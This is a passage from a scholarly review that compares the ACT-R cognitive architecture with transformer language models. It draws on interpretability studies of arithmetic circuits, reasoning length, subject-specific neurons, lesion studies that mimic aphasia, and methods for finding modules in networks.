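Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they disabled all the neurons that matched one pattern, and accuracy on the relevant problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the patterns in a particular problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

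Each of these neurons is arguably a small if-then rule, with a condition and an action. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against rules than against the idea that they fire one at a time. In ACT-R, rules that lead to different answers compete and only one fires, whereas the model adds together the contributions of hundreds of neurons. When the model made mistakes, many neurons still matched, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

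Later work suggests that this arithmetic is more systematic than a "bag" implies. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices. It also describes a study that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that handle addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

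*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a closer parallel to ACT-R. A trained transformer used the same MLP circuit to add numbers whether they appeared directly or as the values of variables, while attention fetched the values. The circuit is rather like a rule with variables, because it applies a general operation to whatever attention supplies. But it isn't serial, since its 28 neurons divide into several parallel calculations, each of which is ambiguous by itself.

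Competition within a single pass can look more human than this. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) decoded the preferred answer at each layer of 18 language models. Asked for the capital of a state such as Illinois, a medium-sized model tended to favour the largest city in its middle layers and the true capital later. Such changes across layers helped predict human response times and other measures, beyond what the models' final outputs could predict. But a production system selects one rule in each cycle, whereas this preference shifted over many layers. The largest model tested favoured the right answer throughout.

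The prediction that only one rule fires at a time therefore seems to fail within a single pass through the network. There is less direct evidence against the prediction of narrow buffers, but none of these studies found a limit of one chunk.

### Written reasoning as a serial bottleneck

A model that writes out its reasoning does have a bottleneck at the point where it chooses each token. GPT-2 small's running vector has 768 numbers, but each token it chooses from its vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits. Later positions can also read the internal states of earlier ones through attention, so the token is not the only channel. But each layer can read only states from the same depth, so a result that first appears in the last layer can reach the early layers only through the token the model writes.

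When a model writes out a long calculation step by step, the process is structured somewhat like ACT-R's. The model writes "7x = 35", and that line becomes part of its input for the next step. The latest line holds the current state of the problem, much as ACT-R's imaginal buffer does, although the earlier lines also stay available. The model chooses one token at a time, usually with some randomness, just as ACT-R chooses one rule at a time.

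Reasoning models also resemble ACT-R in how they learn. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which makes the choices that led to those answers more likely. ACT-R's utility learning does the same for rules. But a token is not equivalent to a rule, since writing "7x = 35" takes several tokens and the model does a good deal of parallel work to produce each one.

If written steps resemble steps of human thought, models should write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues tested this with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that in the published version, which covered seven tasks, the number of tokens correlated with human response times at an average of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. The 0.97 is less impressive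 than it looks because it is based on only seven task averages. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar relationship when people and models had to infer explanations.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the extra tokens might not help the model solve the problems. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote at length about a problem as simple as 2 + 2.

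Hu and Wang repeated this kind of test with two GPT-OSS models. Neither the correlations with human times nor the length of the reasoning on arithmetic problems changed much between effort settings, so the setting was a poor test of whether length matters. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing too much would not easily explain this pattern.

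The training method also seems to matter. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written steps had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Models may therefore learn from reward how to distribute their effort, which would fit the comparison with utility learning.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that models write more on the problems they get wrong, while people spend less time on theirs. Token counts and human times can therefore diverge, although an ACT-R model could include a rule for giving up.

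Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence for ACT-R, because any theory in which harder problems take more steps would predict it. Soar is one such theory, and many others have no production rules at all. A better test would take an ACT-R model of a task and check whether its rule firings and retrieval times predict which parts of a solution take the most tokens, and do so better than a simple count of steps. Researchers would also have to check that the transformer relies on the steps it writes, for instance by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Token counts also miss any reasoning that the transformer does not write out.

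## Language, mathematics, physics and people: specialisation by subject matter

ACT-R divides the mind by operation. It uses different modules to retrieve a fact, change a goal and update the representation of a problem, whatever the person is thinking about. A mind could instead divide its work by subject, which ACT-R does not do. It would then have one system for arithmetic, another for judging what will float and another for guessing what a friend believes, and each would do its own retrieving and updating.

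Brain imaging has produced a good deal of evidence that different parts of the human brain handle different subjects, and in August 2026 a large study reported a similar division of labour in language models.

### Separate networks in the human brain

Language is the best-established case of specialisation by subject matter. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, review the evidence that areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes form a network specialised for language. The network responds to speech and writing, but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* cites studies in which damage to this network impaired language and spared other abilities.

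Researchers have also described a network for reasoning about the physical world and one for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people think and feel. A fourth, the multiple-demand network, responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones and supports mathematics, logic and the reading of computer code.

The multiple-demand network doesn't quite fit a division by subject, because it responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. ACT-R seems to fit this network best. The network includes frontal, parietal and cingulate areas, and Anderson's group placed the retrieval, imaginal and goal modules in areas of those three kinds. Many of the group's imaging experiments used algebra or deliberate memorising, the sort of tasks that engage this network. ACT-R may therefore describe how one general-purpose network divides its work, rather than how the whole mind does.

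Language is a harder case for ACT-R, even as a theory of human cognition. *Robust effects of working memory demand during naturalistic language comprehension* (Shain, Blank and colleagues, 2022) reports that when people listened to stories, activity in the language network rose at words that required them to retrieve earlier words, even after accounting for how predictable each word was. The study found no such effect in the multiple-demand network. If people use a separate working memory for language, then Lewis and Vasishth's account of reading, which uses ACT-R's general-purpose retrieval, has the wrong memory system.

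The evidence is mixed. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* lists experiments in which people had to understand language while doing a demanding non-verbal task. Doing both was harder than the difficulty of each would predict, which suggests that the two tasks share some limited resource.

### Localisers for language models

Because the language network's exact position differs between people, neuroscientists find it in each person with a test called a localiser. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and the researchers select the places that respond more to the sentences.

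AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models the same 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They looked at the entries, or units, of the running vector after each layer and selected the 1% that distinguished the two most strongly. Disabling these units in ten of the models severely impaired their language. One model, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", produced "fool" over and over. It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were disabled instead. Disabling only the top 0.125% noticeably lowered scores on three language tests.

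The method worked much less well for other abilities. The researchers looked for an equivalent of the multiple-demand network by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about a person's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Disabling the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

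Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried again with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters and got worse results. On a mathematics test, disabling the least active units did more damage than disabling the most active ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, the mathematics units mattered more than the theory-of-mind units.

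These failures could mean that the models have no such modules, or that the localiser can't find them. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the theory-of-mind localiser had only ten stories of each kind and a difference in activity need not affect the model's answer. The success with language is also open to doubt. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the localiser may simply have picked out entries of the running vector that are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Disturbing these entries makes models break down.

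### Linguistic form and everything else

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In their experiments, a circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task when everything outside it receives activity from a misleading input.

Five of the tasks tested linguistic form, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or forming the plural of a made-up noun. The other five included naming a country's capital and remembering which object was in which box. If the models had a language module, the circuits for the five linguistic tasks should have overlapped with one another but not with those for the other five.

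Circuits for two tasks about form overlapped only slightly more (median 15%) than circuits for a task about form and one of the other tasks (11%). The separation was clearer when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits for form typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on other tasks about form but at most 5% on the rest, and clustering these scores grouped all five form tasks together. Because 11% is still low, the form circuits are at best a loose family of mechanisms.

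Some of the higher overlaps look more like a division by operation than by subject matter. Three tasks shared 27% of their circuits on average: working out who received a bottle of water, what was in a box, and what colour a textbook was. Their subjects differ, but each requires the model to find what goes with a given item. Doing sums and choosing a year later than 1842 are both mathematical, but their circuits did not overlap especially strongly.

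Almost all the connections shared by every circuit were between MLPs. ACT-R's single retrieval module might have shown up as a group of attention heads that every task used, but there was little sign of such a group. However, some of these tasks may not need the kind of retrieval ACT-R describes.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The strongest evidence for a division by subject comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

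Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" was paired with "130 − 129 =", and a question about how Ali felt after winning a competition with one about how Ali felt after losing it. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers, and selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

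The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons they share divided by the number used by at least one of them. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task used 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 neurons if they were in the same domain and about 120 if they were not. Random sets of that size would share only a handful, so even tasks in different domains shared many more neurons than expected by chance.

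When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, was 0.78. The pattern held in each of the six models.

To test whether the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their activity with what it would have been on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

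| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

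This way of disrupting neurons exaggerates the damage, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers also set the neurons to zero. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other physical tasks by 3.7 points, instead of 14.9, and on tasks in other domains by 0.6. The effect was still selective, but the model largely worked without these neurons.

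Of the four subjects, social reasoning shows the weakest specialisation. The difference in accuracy loss between social and other tasks was not statistically significant. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that, in a model whose training encourages similar units to lie close together, units for theory of mind were much less selective than units for mathematics. Perhaps social reasoning is harder to separate from language use. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models use some of the same machinery to reason about minds and to interpret what a speaker means.

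The specialised neurons also form only a small core. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Selecting more neurons inevitably brings these two figures somewhat closer together, but many of the less important neurons could still be shared across domains.

### Subjects, or just vocabulary?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the neurons might track topics without doing any of the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

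They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It got both versions of a question right 77% of the time in language and between 3% and 9% of the time in the other three domains, which is below the 25% expected by chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other three domains but did not clearly separate those three from each other. The division therefore doesn't follow automatically from the choice of questions. However, GPT-2 small is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and probably represents topics less well too, so this result can't rule out the topic explanation.

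The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best of four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an index of only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for similarity on this measure, but the remaining effect was about a third as large as when they controlled for the other measures.

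These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Arithmetic tasks end in numbers, many social tasks in emotions, and grammar tasks in word forms. The researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that many neurons at that position directly raise the scores of certain numbers. Some of the apparent subject modules may therefore specialise in kinds of answer. Answer type can't be the whole explanation, because the formal tasks include logic questions answered "yes" or "no" and code that prints the name of a fruit.

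### What the study leaves open for ACT-R

Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons. If a transformer has anything like a general retrieval system, it is more likely to be in attention, since in Peng and colleagues' experiments the MLPs were the preferred store and attention provided much of the access. Han and colleagues also looked only at the last position, whereas in Meng and colleagues' account the model retrieves a fact while it processes the name of the subject, which usually comes earlier.

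The paired questions also miss any component that does the same thing in both versions. The goal in both "132 − 129" and "130 − 129" is to subtract, so a goal module would be in the same state both times and would score zero, however much the model depended on it.

ACT-R predicts some specialisation by subject, because its general modules contain chunks and rules that are specific to particular subjects. If someone lost every chunk about floating and sinking, their physical reasoning would suffer but their grammar would not. Two arithmetic tasks would share chunks that are not needed to answer a question about Ali's feelings. If the neurons that Han and colleagues found are the contents of memory, their result is roughly what ACT-R predicts.

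The result counts against one version of ACT-R's claim, in which each buffer is a fixed set of MLP neurons. The contents of the imaginal and retrieval buffers should differ between the two versions of a question, whatever its subject. Those neurons should therefore have ranked highly in every domain, and disrupting them should have harmed performance in all of them. That did not happen. But a buffer could also be a set of directions in the running vector that different neurons write to depending on the subject, and the study did not test for this.

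The comparison with the brain is less certain than the division itself. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and the researchers assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network is generally thought to do. Language models also learn from human-written text, so they are not a fully independent example of an intelligent system with this division.

### Giving a language model aphasia

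Other researchers have looked for divisions within language by imitating aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia struggle to speak and use broken grammar, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged the experts that mattered most for grammar or for meaning in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and compared the output with transcripts of patients. Widespread damage produced Broca-like speech, while damage to fewer experts produced Wernicke-like speech. Retraining the intact experts restored some of the lost ability.

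In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a similar model without experts and a text version of a standard clinical test. In both models, damaging components linked to one type of aphasia caused more aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size. The effects were easier to localise in the model with experts.

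*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose loss makes a model sound like a person with aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier also learned to recognise the gibberish typical of a broken model. The researchers then disabled heads until the classifier judged the output to be aphasic, and restored any they had not needed to disable. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

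Such a search shows that a suitable set of heads exists, but not that those heads normally handle grammar or meaning, because the researchers tried many combinations and kept one that gave the desired result. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, and the effects of removing heads did not carry over reliably to other tasks. The paper concludes that language functions in these models are both localised and entangled, which fits "preferred sites" better than modules. It also cites Roll and colleagues, who found that the errors of damaged models do not really resemble those of patients.

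According to research that Hanna and colleagues summarise, the brain's language network responds about equally to grammar and meaning, so a clean split between the two in a model would not match it. There is better evidence that models reuse components within grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units.

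### Can both divisions hold?

A company can have separate sales and accounts departments, and also separate French and Japanese offices. Knowing that the offices are separate does not tell us whether each has its own accountants.

A transformer's MLPs might store knowledge by subject while the same attention heads retrieve it for every subject. ACT-R would then be a good description of how the network retrieves knowledge, and Han and colleagues' domains would describe how that knowledge is arranged. Nothing in Han and colleagues' results contradicts this, but Hanna and colleagues found no heads common to all ten tasks, which is weak evidence against it.

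Alternatively, a network might have separate retrieval, goal and problem-state modules for each subject. ACT-R's list of operations would still be useful, but its claim that the same module performs each operation for every subject would be false for that network. Shain and colleagues' results suggest that people have something similar for language, which appears to use its own working memory.

A component that looks general at a coarse scale may contain specialists at a finer one. The Common Model of Cognition has five large components, and Sibert and colleagues suggest that later studies could split some of them, for example by separating vision from hearing.

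Han and colleagues think that subject modules arise because mixing different kinds of reasoning in the same neurons would cause interference. A detective novel may require a reader to think about motives and bullet trajectories at the same time, and learning about one could overwrite knowledge of the other. This explanation is reasonable, but it gives an equally good reason to expect modules for different operations, since a goal and an intermediate result are also in use at the same time and would also interfere if a network mixed them up.

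### Crossing subject with operation

To find out whether a network divides labour by subject or by operation, we can vary the two independently. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports a similar study in people, which varied both what they read and what they had to do with it. The material had a stronger effect in the language network, and the task had a stronger effect in the multiple-demand network. The human brain therefore seems to divide labour in both ways.

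For a transformer, the researcher could write pairs of questions like these, where the slash separates the two versions:

| Subject | Only the goal changes | Only the fact to recall changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Which is larger / smaller: (A) 8 × 7 or (B) 50? | Is 8 × 7 / 8 × 6 more than 50: (A) yes or (B) no? |
| Physics | Which is heavier / lighter: (A) a brick or (B) a sponge of the same size? | Does a brick / a cork sink in water: (A) yes or (B) no? |
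| People | Who is happier / sadder: (A) the winner or (B) the loser? | Is someone who has just won / lost likely to be pleased: (A) yes or (B) no? |

Every answer is A or B, so components can't overlap just because they produce similar words. The researcher would score attention heads and MLP neurons at every position, and look for shared directions in the running vector. If the network divides its work by operation, the components that respond to a change of goal in mathematics should also respond to one in physics. If it divides its work by subject, those components should overlap more with the ones that respond to a change of fact in mathematics. Attention might show one pattern and the MLPs the other.

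Overlap is only suggestive, so the researcher should also swap states between subjects. The base question could be "Which is heavier: (A) a brick or (B) a sponge of the same size?", and the source "Which is smaller: (A) 50 or (B) 8 × 7?" The answer to both is A. If the researcher copies only the goal, "pick the lesser", from the source into the base, a network with a single goal module should choose the sponge and answer B. If goals copied from other physics questions change the answer but goals copied from mathematics never do, the network has a separate goal state for each subject.

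## Searching for modules without a theory of what they do

The neurons Han and colleagues studied fell into groups that largely matched four subjects, but the researchers had chosen the 46 tasks with those subjects in mind. Other tasks might have produced other groups. Some researchers therefore look for structure in a network's connections or activity first, and ask afterwards what each part does. If such a search found a retrieval or goal module without being designed to, that would be impressive evidence for ACT-R's divisions.

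### Cutting a network into pieces

For Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, a module is a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. They treat the network as a graph, in which a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers and the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign, gives the strength of the line. The normalised cut measures how well a division into groups *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>k</sub>* separates the network:

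$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here *W* is the total strength of the connections between group *i* and everything outside it. The volume, vol, adds up the connections of every neuron in the group, so it counts internal connections twice. A low value means that little connection strength crosses the boundaries between groups.

Suppose a network has six units in three layers, with A1 and A2 in the first, B1 and B2 in the second, and C1 and C2 in the third. Connections of strength 9 join A1 to B1 to C1, and A2 to B2 to C2. The other four connections between neighbouring layers have strength 1.

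| Division | Strength cut | Volumes | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 / A2, B2, C2 | 4 | 40 and 40 | 4/40 + 4/40 = 0.20 |
| A1, A2 / B1, B2, C1, C2 | 20 | 20 and 60 | 20/20 + 20/60 = 1.33 |
| A1, B2, C1 / A2, B1, C2 | 36 | 40 and 40 | 36/40 + 36/40 = 1.80 |

The first division is clearly the best, and it follows the two strong chains. But any network with a few large weights will have some good division by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and measure the network again. In the toy network, swapping the strengths of A1–B2 and A2–B2 raises the lowest possible value from 0.20 to 0.625, so the original arrangement was more modular than expected from the sizes of its weights alone.

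Of the image classifiers the researchers tested, large ones trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks varied. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained to recognise clothing was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled versions. The same was true of only 1 of 10 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 5 of those 10 were less modular than all their shuffled versions. Even the networks that were more modular than their shuffled versions were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

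The method would need changes for a transformer, where the residual stream lets a neuron affect any later layer and not just the next one.

### Do the clusters do anything?

A tightly connected group of neurons doesn't necessarily have a function of its own. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons in image networks do in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They grouped neurons either by their weights or by how closely their activity was correlated, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

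Disabling a cluster did unusually severe damage more often than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was more important than a random group in only some of the networks. The researchers also created images to excite a whole cluster at once. In one mid-sized network, these images excited clusters of correlated neurons roughly twice as strongly as random groups. This is partly expected, since neurons that tend to be active together should be easy to excite together. Clusters based on weights alone avoid this problem, and in two large networks they responded about 10 to 20% more strongly than random groups.

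The clusters did not correspond to the categories the networks were trained to recognise. Disabling a cluster usually affected the categories more evenly than disabling a random group did. The clusters are therefore related to function, but the method does not identify which function.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that modules should be defined as groups of weights rather than neurons. In their view, weights do the computing and neurons only carry signals, so two functions can share neurons without sharing weights. To find the weights used for a chosen function, they froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. The remaining weights are roughly those the network needs for that function. Because the researcher has to choose the function, masks can be used to test a guess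 about modules but not to discover modules without one.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the network had partly specialised. In another, a network received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. The results for a simple feedforward network were:

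| Weights kept | *a* + *b* correct | *c* + *d* correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in that mask | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice. ACT-R would use the same rules and facts for both sums, and this reuse is a main reason for having general modules. The result may not hold for transformers, which by design reuse weights to some extent, applying the same ones at every position in a text. *Assign and Add* describes a small transformer that used a single circuit to add numbers from different sources.

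Masks also found weights in image networks that mattered mainly for one category, whereas clustering neurons had not found this specialisation. The networks and methods differed, but the contrast suggests that the choice of unit, weights or neurons, affects which modules a search finds.

### Grouping a language model's neurons by activity

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for modules in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran a large set of texts through each model and recorded every MLP neuron's average activity over each text. They then divided the neurons and texts together into a fixed number of modules, each with its own neurons and texts.

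The algorithm maximises a score, which is the average activity of neurons on their own module's texts multiplied by a factor that penalises very small modules. It starts from a rough grouping, moves each neuron to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. With ten modules in the largest model, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's texts. K-means, a standard clustering method, achieved 0.64.

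The researchers also tried to predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from each module's average activity. With 15 modules, they were right for 82% of new texts, compared with 79% for K-means. The modules' activity therefore contains information about the kind of text, though the new method is only slightly better than K-means.

Yu and colleagues named the modules using language models' summaries of the texts that activated each one most. The names were mostly subjects and genres, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. The name "information retrieval", given to one module, describes a kind of text rather than the act of fetching something from memory.

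This method could hardly have found ACT-R's modules. If certain neurons were active whenever the model retrieved a fact, and retrieval took up a fifth of every text, their average activity would be about the same on a text about law as on one about cooking. Yu and colleagues rescale each neuron's activity by how much it varies between texts, so only noise would determine which module these neurons were assigned to. The method doesn't require a theory of what a module does, but it does rely on each module being more active on some texts than on others. Subjects differ between texts, while retrieving facts and keeping track of goals happen in almost any text.

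The agreement with earlier work is also less independent than it looks. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) started from seven named capabilities and found that each had largely distinct neurons, except that those for translation and linguistic tasks overlapped. Yu and colleagues found similar categories without naming them first, but they had followed that study in selecting a balanced set of texts. Their algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one module, so it cannot detect neurons that serve several.

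### Cognitive skills and weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) listed 53 skills, including functions closer to ACT-R's, such as procedural memory, semantic memory (memory for facts), working memory and goal setting. They then used GPT-3.5 to label each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills it required.

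For each dataset, the researchers removed the least important weights from three Llama-type models and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. A matrix is one of the large tables of weights in a layer, such as the one that computes queries. A matrix had a strong link to planning if most of it remained for datasets that needed planning. The researchers then ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely connected groups of points, on both the skills and the matrices.

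The matrices formed communities with distinct mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills did not match the four categories the researchers had taken from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, about what chance would give.

The researchers also trained only the matrices whose community matched a dataset's skills. This worked no better than training a random selection of the same size, and training all the matrices worked best. However, each randomly chosen matrix was the same type as the one it replaced and only a layer or two away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the two selections would perform alike even in a fairly modular network.

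The study has other weaknesses as a test of ACT-R. Its scheme put procedural and semantic memory in the same category, so even a perfect match would not have shown that facts and procedures are separate. It also linked skills to matrices only through GPT-3.5's judgements, so two skills that GPT-3.5 usually tagged together would look alike inside any model. Each matrix involves thousands of neurons, which could easily hide smaller modules.

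### Finding a few heads among a thousand

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched the attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, so testing each alone takes 1,024 evaluations. The researchers needed as few as 100. In each evaluation they disabled a different random selection of heads, then worked out which heads best explained the changes in the score:

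$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

The vector *y* contains the scores from *M* evaluations. Each row of *Φ* records which heads were off in one evaluation, *β*<sub>0</sub> is the score with every head on, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the estimated effect of disabling head *j*. The last term pushes most of the effects to zero. The method, called compressed sensing, works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. Laboratories similarly rely on only a few people being infected when they mix many people's samples to find those who are.

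Across six Llama and Qwen models, disabling five attention heads lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 22.8 to 60.5 percentage points. The average score on four general tests fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads found with these problems also lowered scores on plain arithmetic by 60 points, so the heads were not specific to one test.

Two heads accounted for most of the effect in that model, and disabling them alone lowered the score by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied the same two heads in their work on arithmetic. One usually attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The apparent mathematics module therefore consists largely of heads that fetch numbers from the prompt.

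These heads are the closest any of these searches has come to a module like ACT-R's, because they perform an identifiable operation and don't just share a subject. But ACT-R's retrieval module would also fetch names and dates, and removing these heads barely lowered scores on the general tests. Fetching a number from the prompt may be closer to reading than to remembering.

Bair and colleagues found some heads that several capabilities depended on. Disabling one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general tests, though the average score on tests of swearing and rhyming hardly changed. With the head disabled, the model often repeated a single sentence or gave the same piece of code whatever the question. This suggests that the head supports something basic to coherent answers, and it is poor evidence of a general retrieval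 module.

The task-specific heads are not complete modules either, because the models performed badly when the researchers kept those heads and disabled most of the others. The search was also unreliable beyond the top few heads. With 100 evaluations, it found on average only a third of the five heads that mattered most in tests of one head at a time.

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for sets of heads that met a limited test of sufficiency, in which any ten heads from a set had to restore at least a quarter of the performance that the model lost without the candidate heads. In Gemma-9B, grammar, arithmetic and word problems each had a few dominant heads of their own. Grammar and arithmetic shared many weaker heads, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of the strong ones.

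Removing heads can improve a model's performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) disabled up to three heads in SmolLM3, a small language model, and its arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions they had not used to choose the heads. They also proved that, in a simplified model, training on two conflicting tasks can concentrate the conflict in one head, so removing that head improves performance on one task and worsens it on the other. Deleting a misleading rule from an ACT-R model could have a similar effect, but deleting a whole module should rarely help.

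### Sorting heads by stages of thought

Other researchers begin with a theory of human thought and fit the heads into it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, reviewed dozens of kinds of head that other researchers had described and assigned them to four stages:

- Knowledge recalling brings in what the model learned in training.
- In-context identification picks out structure and meaning in the prompt.
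- Latent reasoning combines this information.
- Expression preparation turns the result into words.

The stages draw partly on ACT-R, which the survey summarises as five modules: perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and motor control. That list is closer to the Common Model of Cognition, since ACT-R has no single working memory module. Zheng and colleagues also point out that few known heads belong to the first or last of the four stages.

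The survey is a useful catalogue, but being able to sort attention heads into its stages is not evidence that transformers think in those stages. Every head reads some information and passes some on, so a scheme with broad enough categories will have a place for it.

The survey could easily have classified some heads differently. It puts heads that spread their attention evenly over the options in a multiple-choice question under knowledge recalling, although the options are in the prompt. It puts "retrieval heads", which locate a particular passage in a long text, under in-context identification, whereas the researchers who treat attention as memory would call this retrieval. Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the prompt, come under latent reasoning. Careful people could disagree about all three placements, and no experiment in the survey would settle the disagreement.

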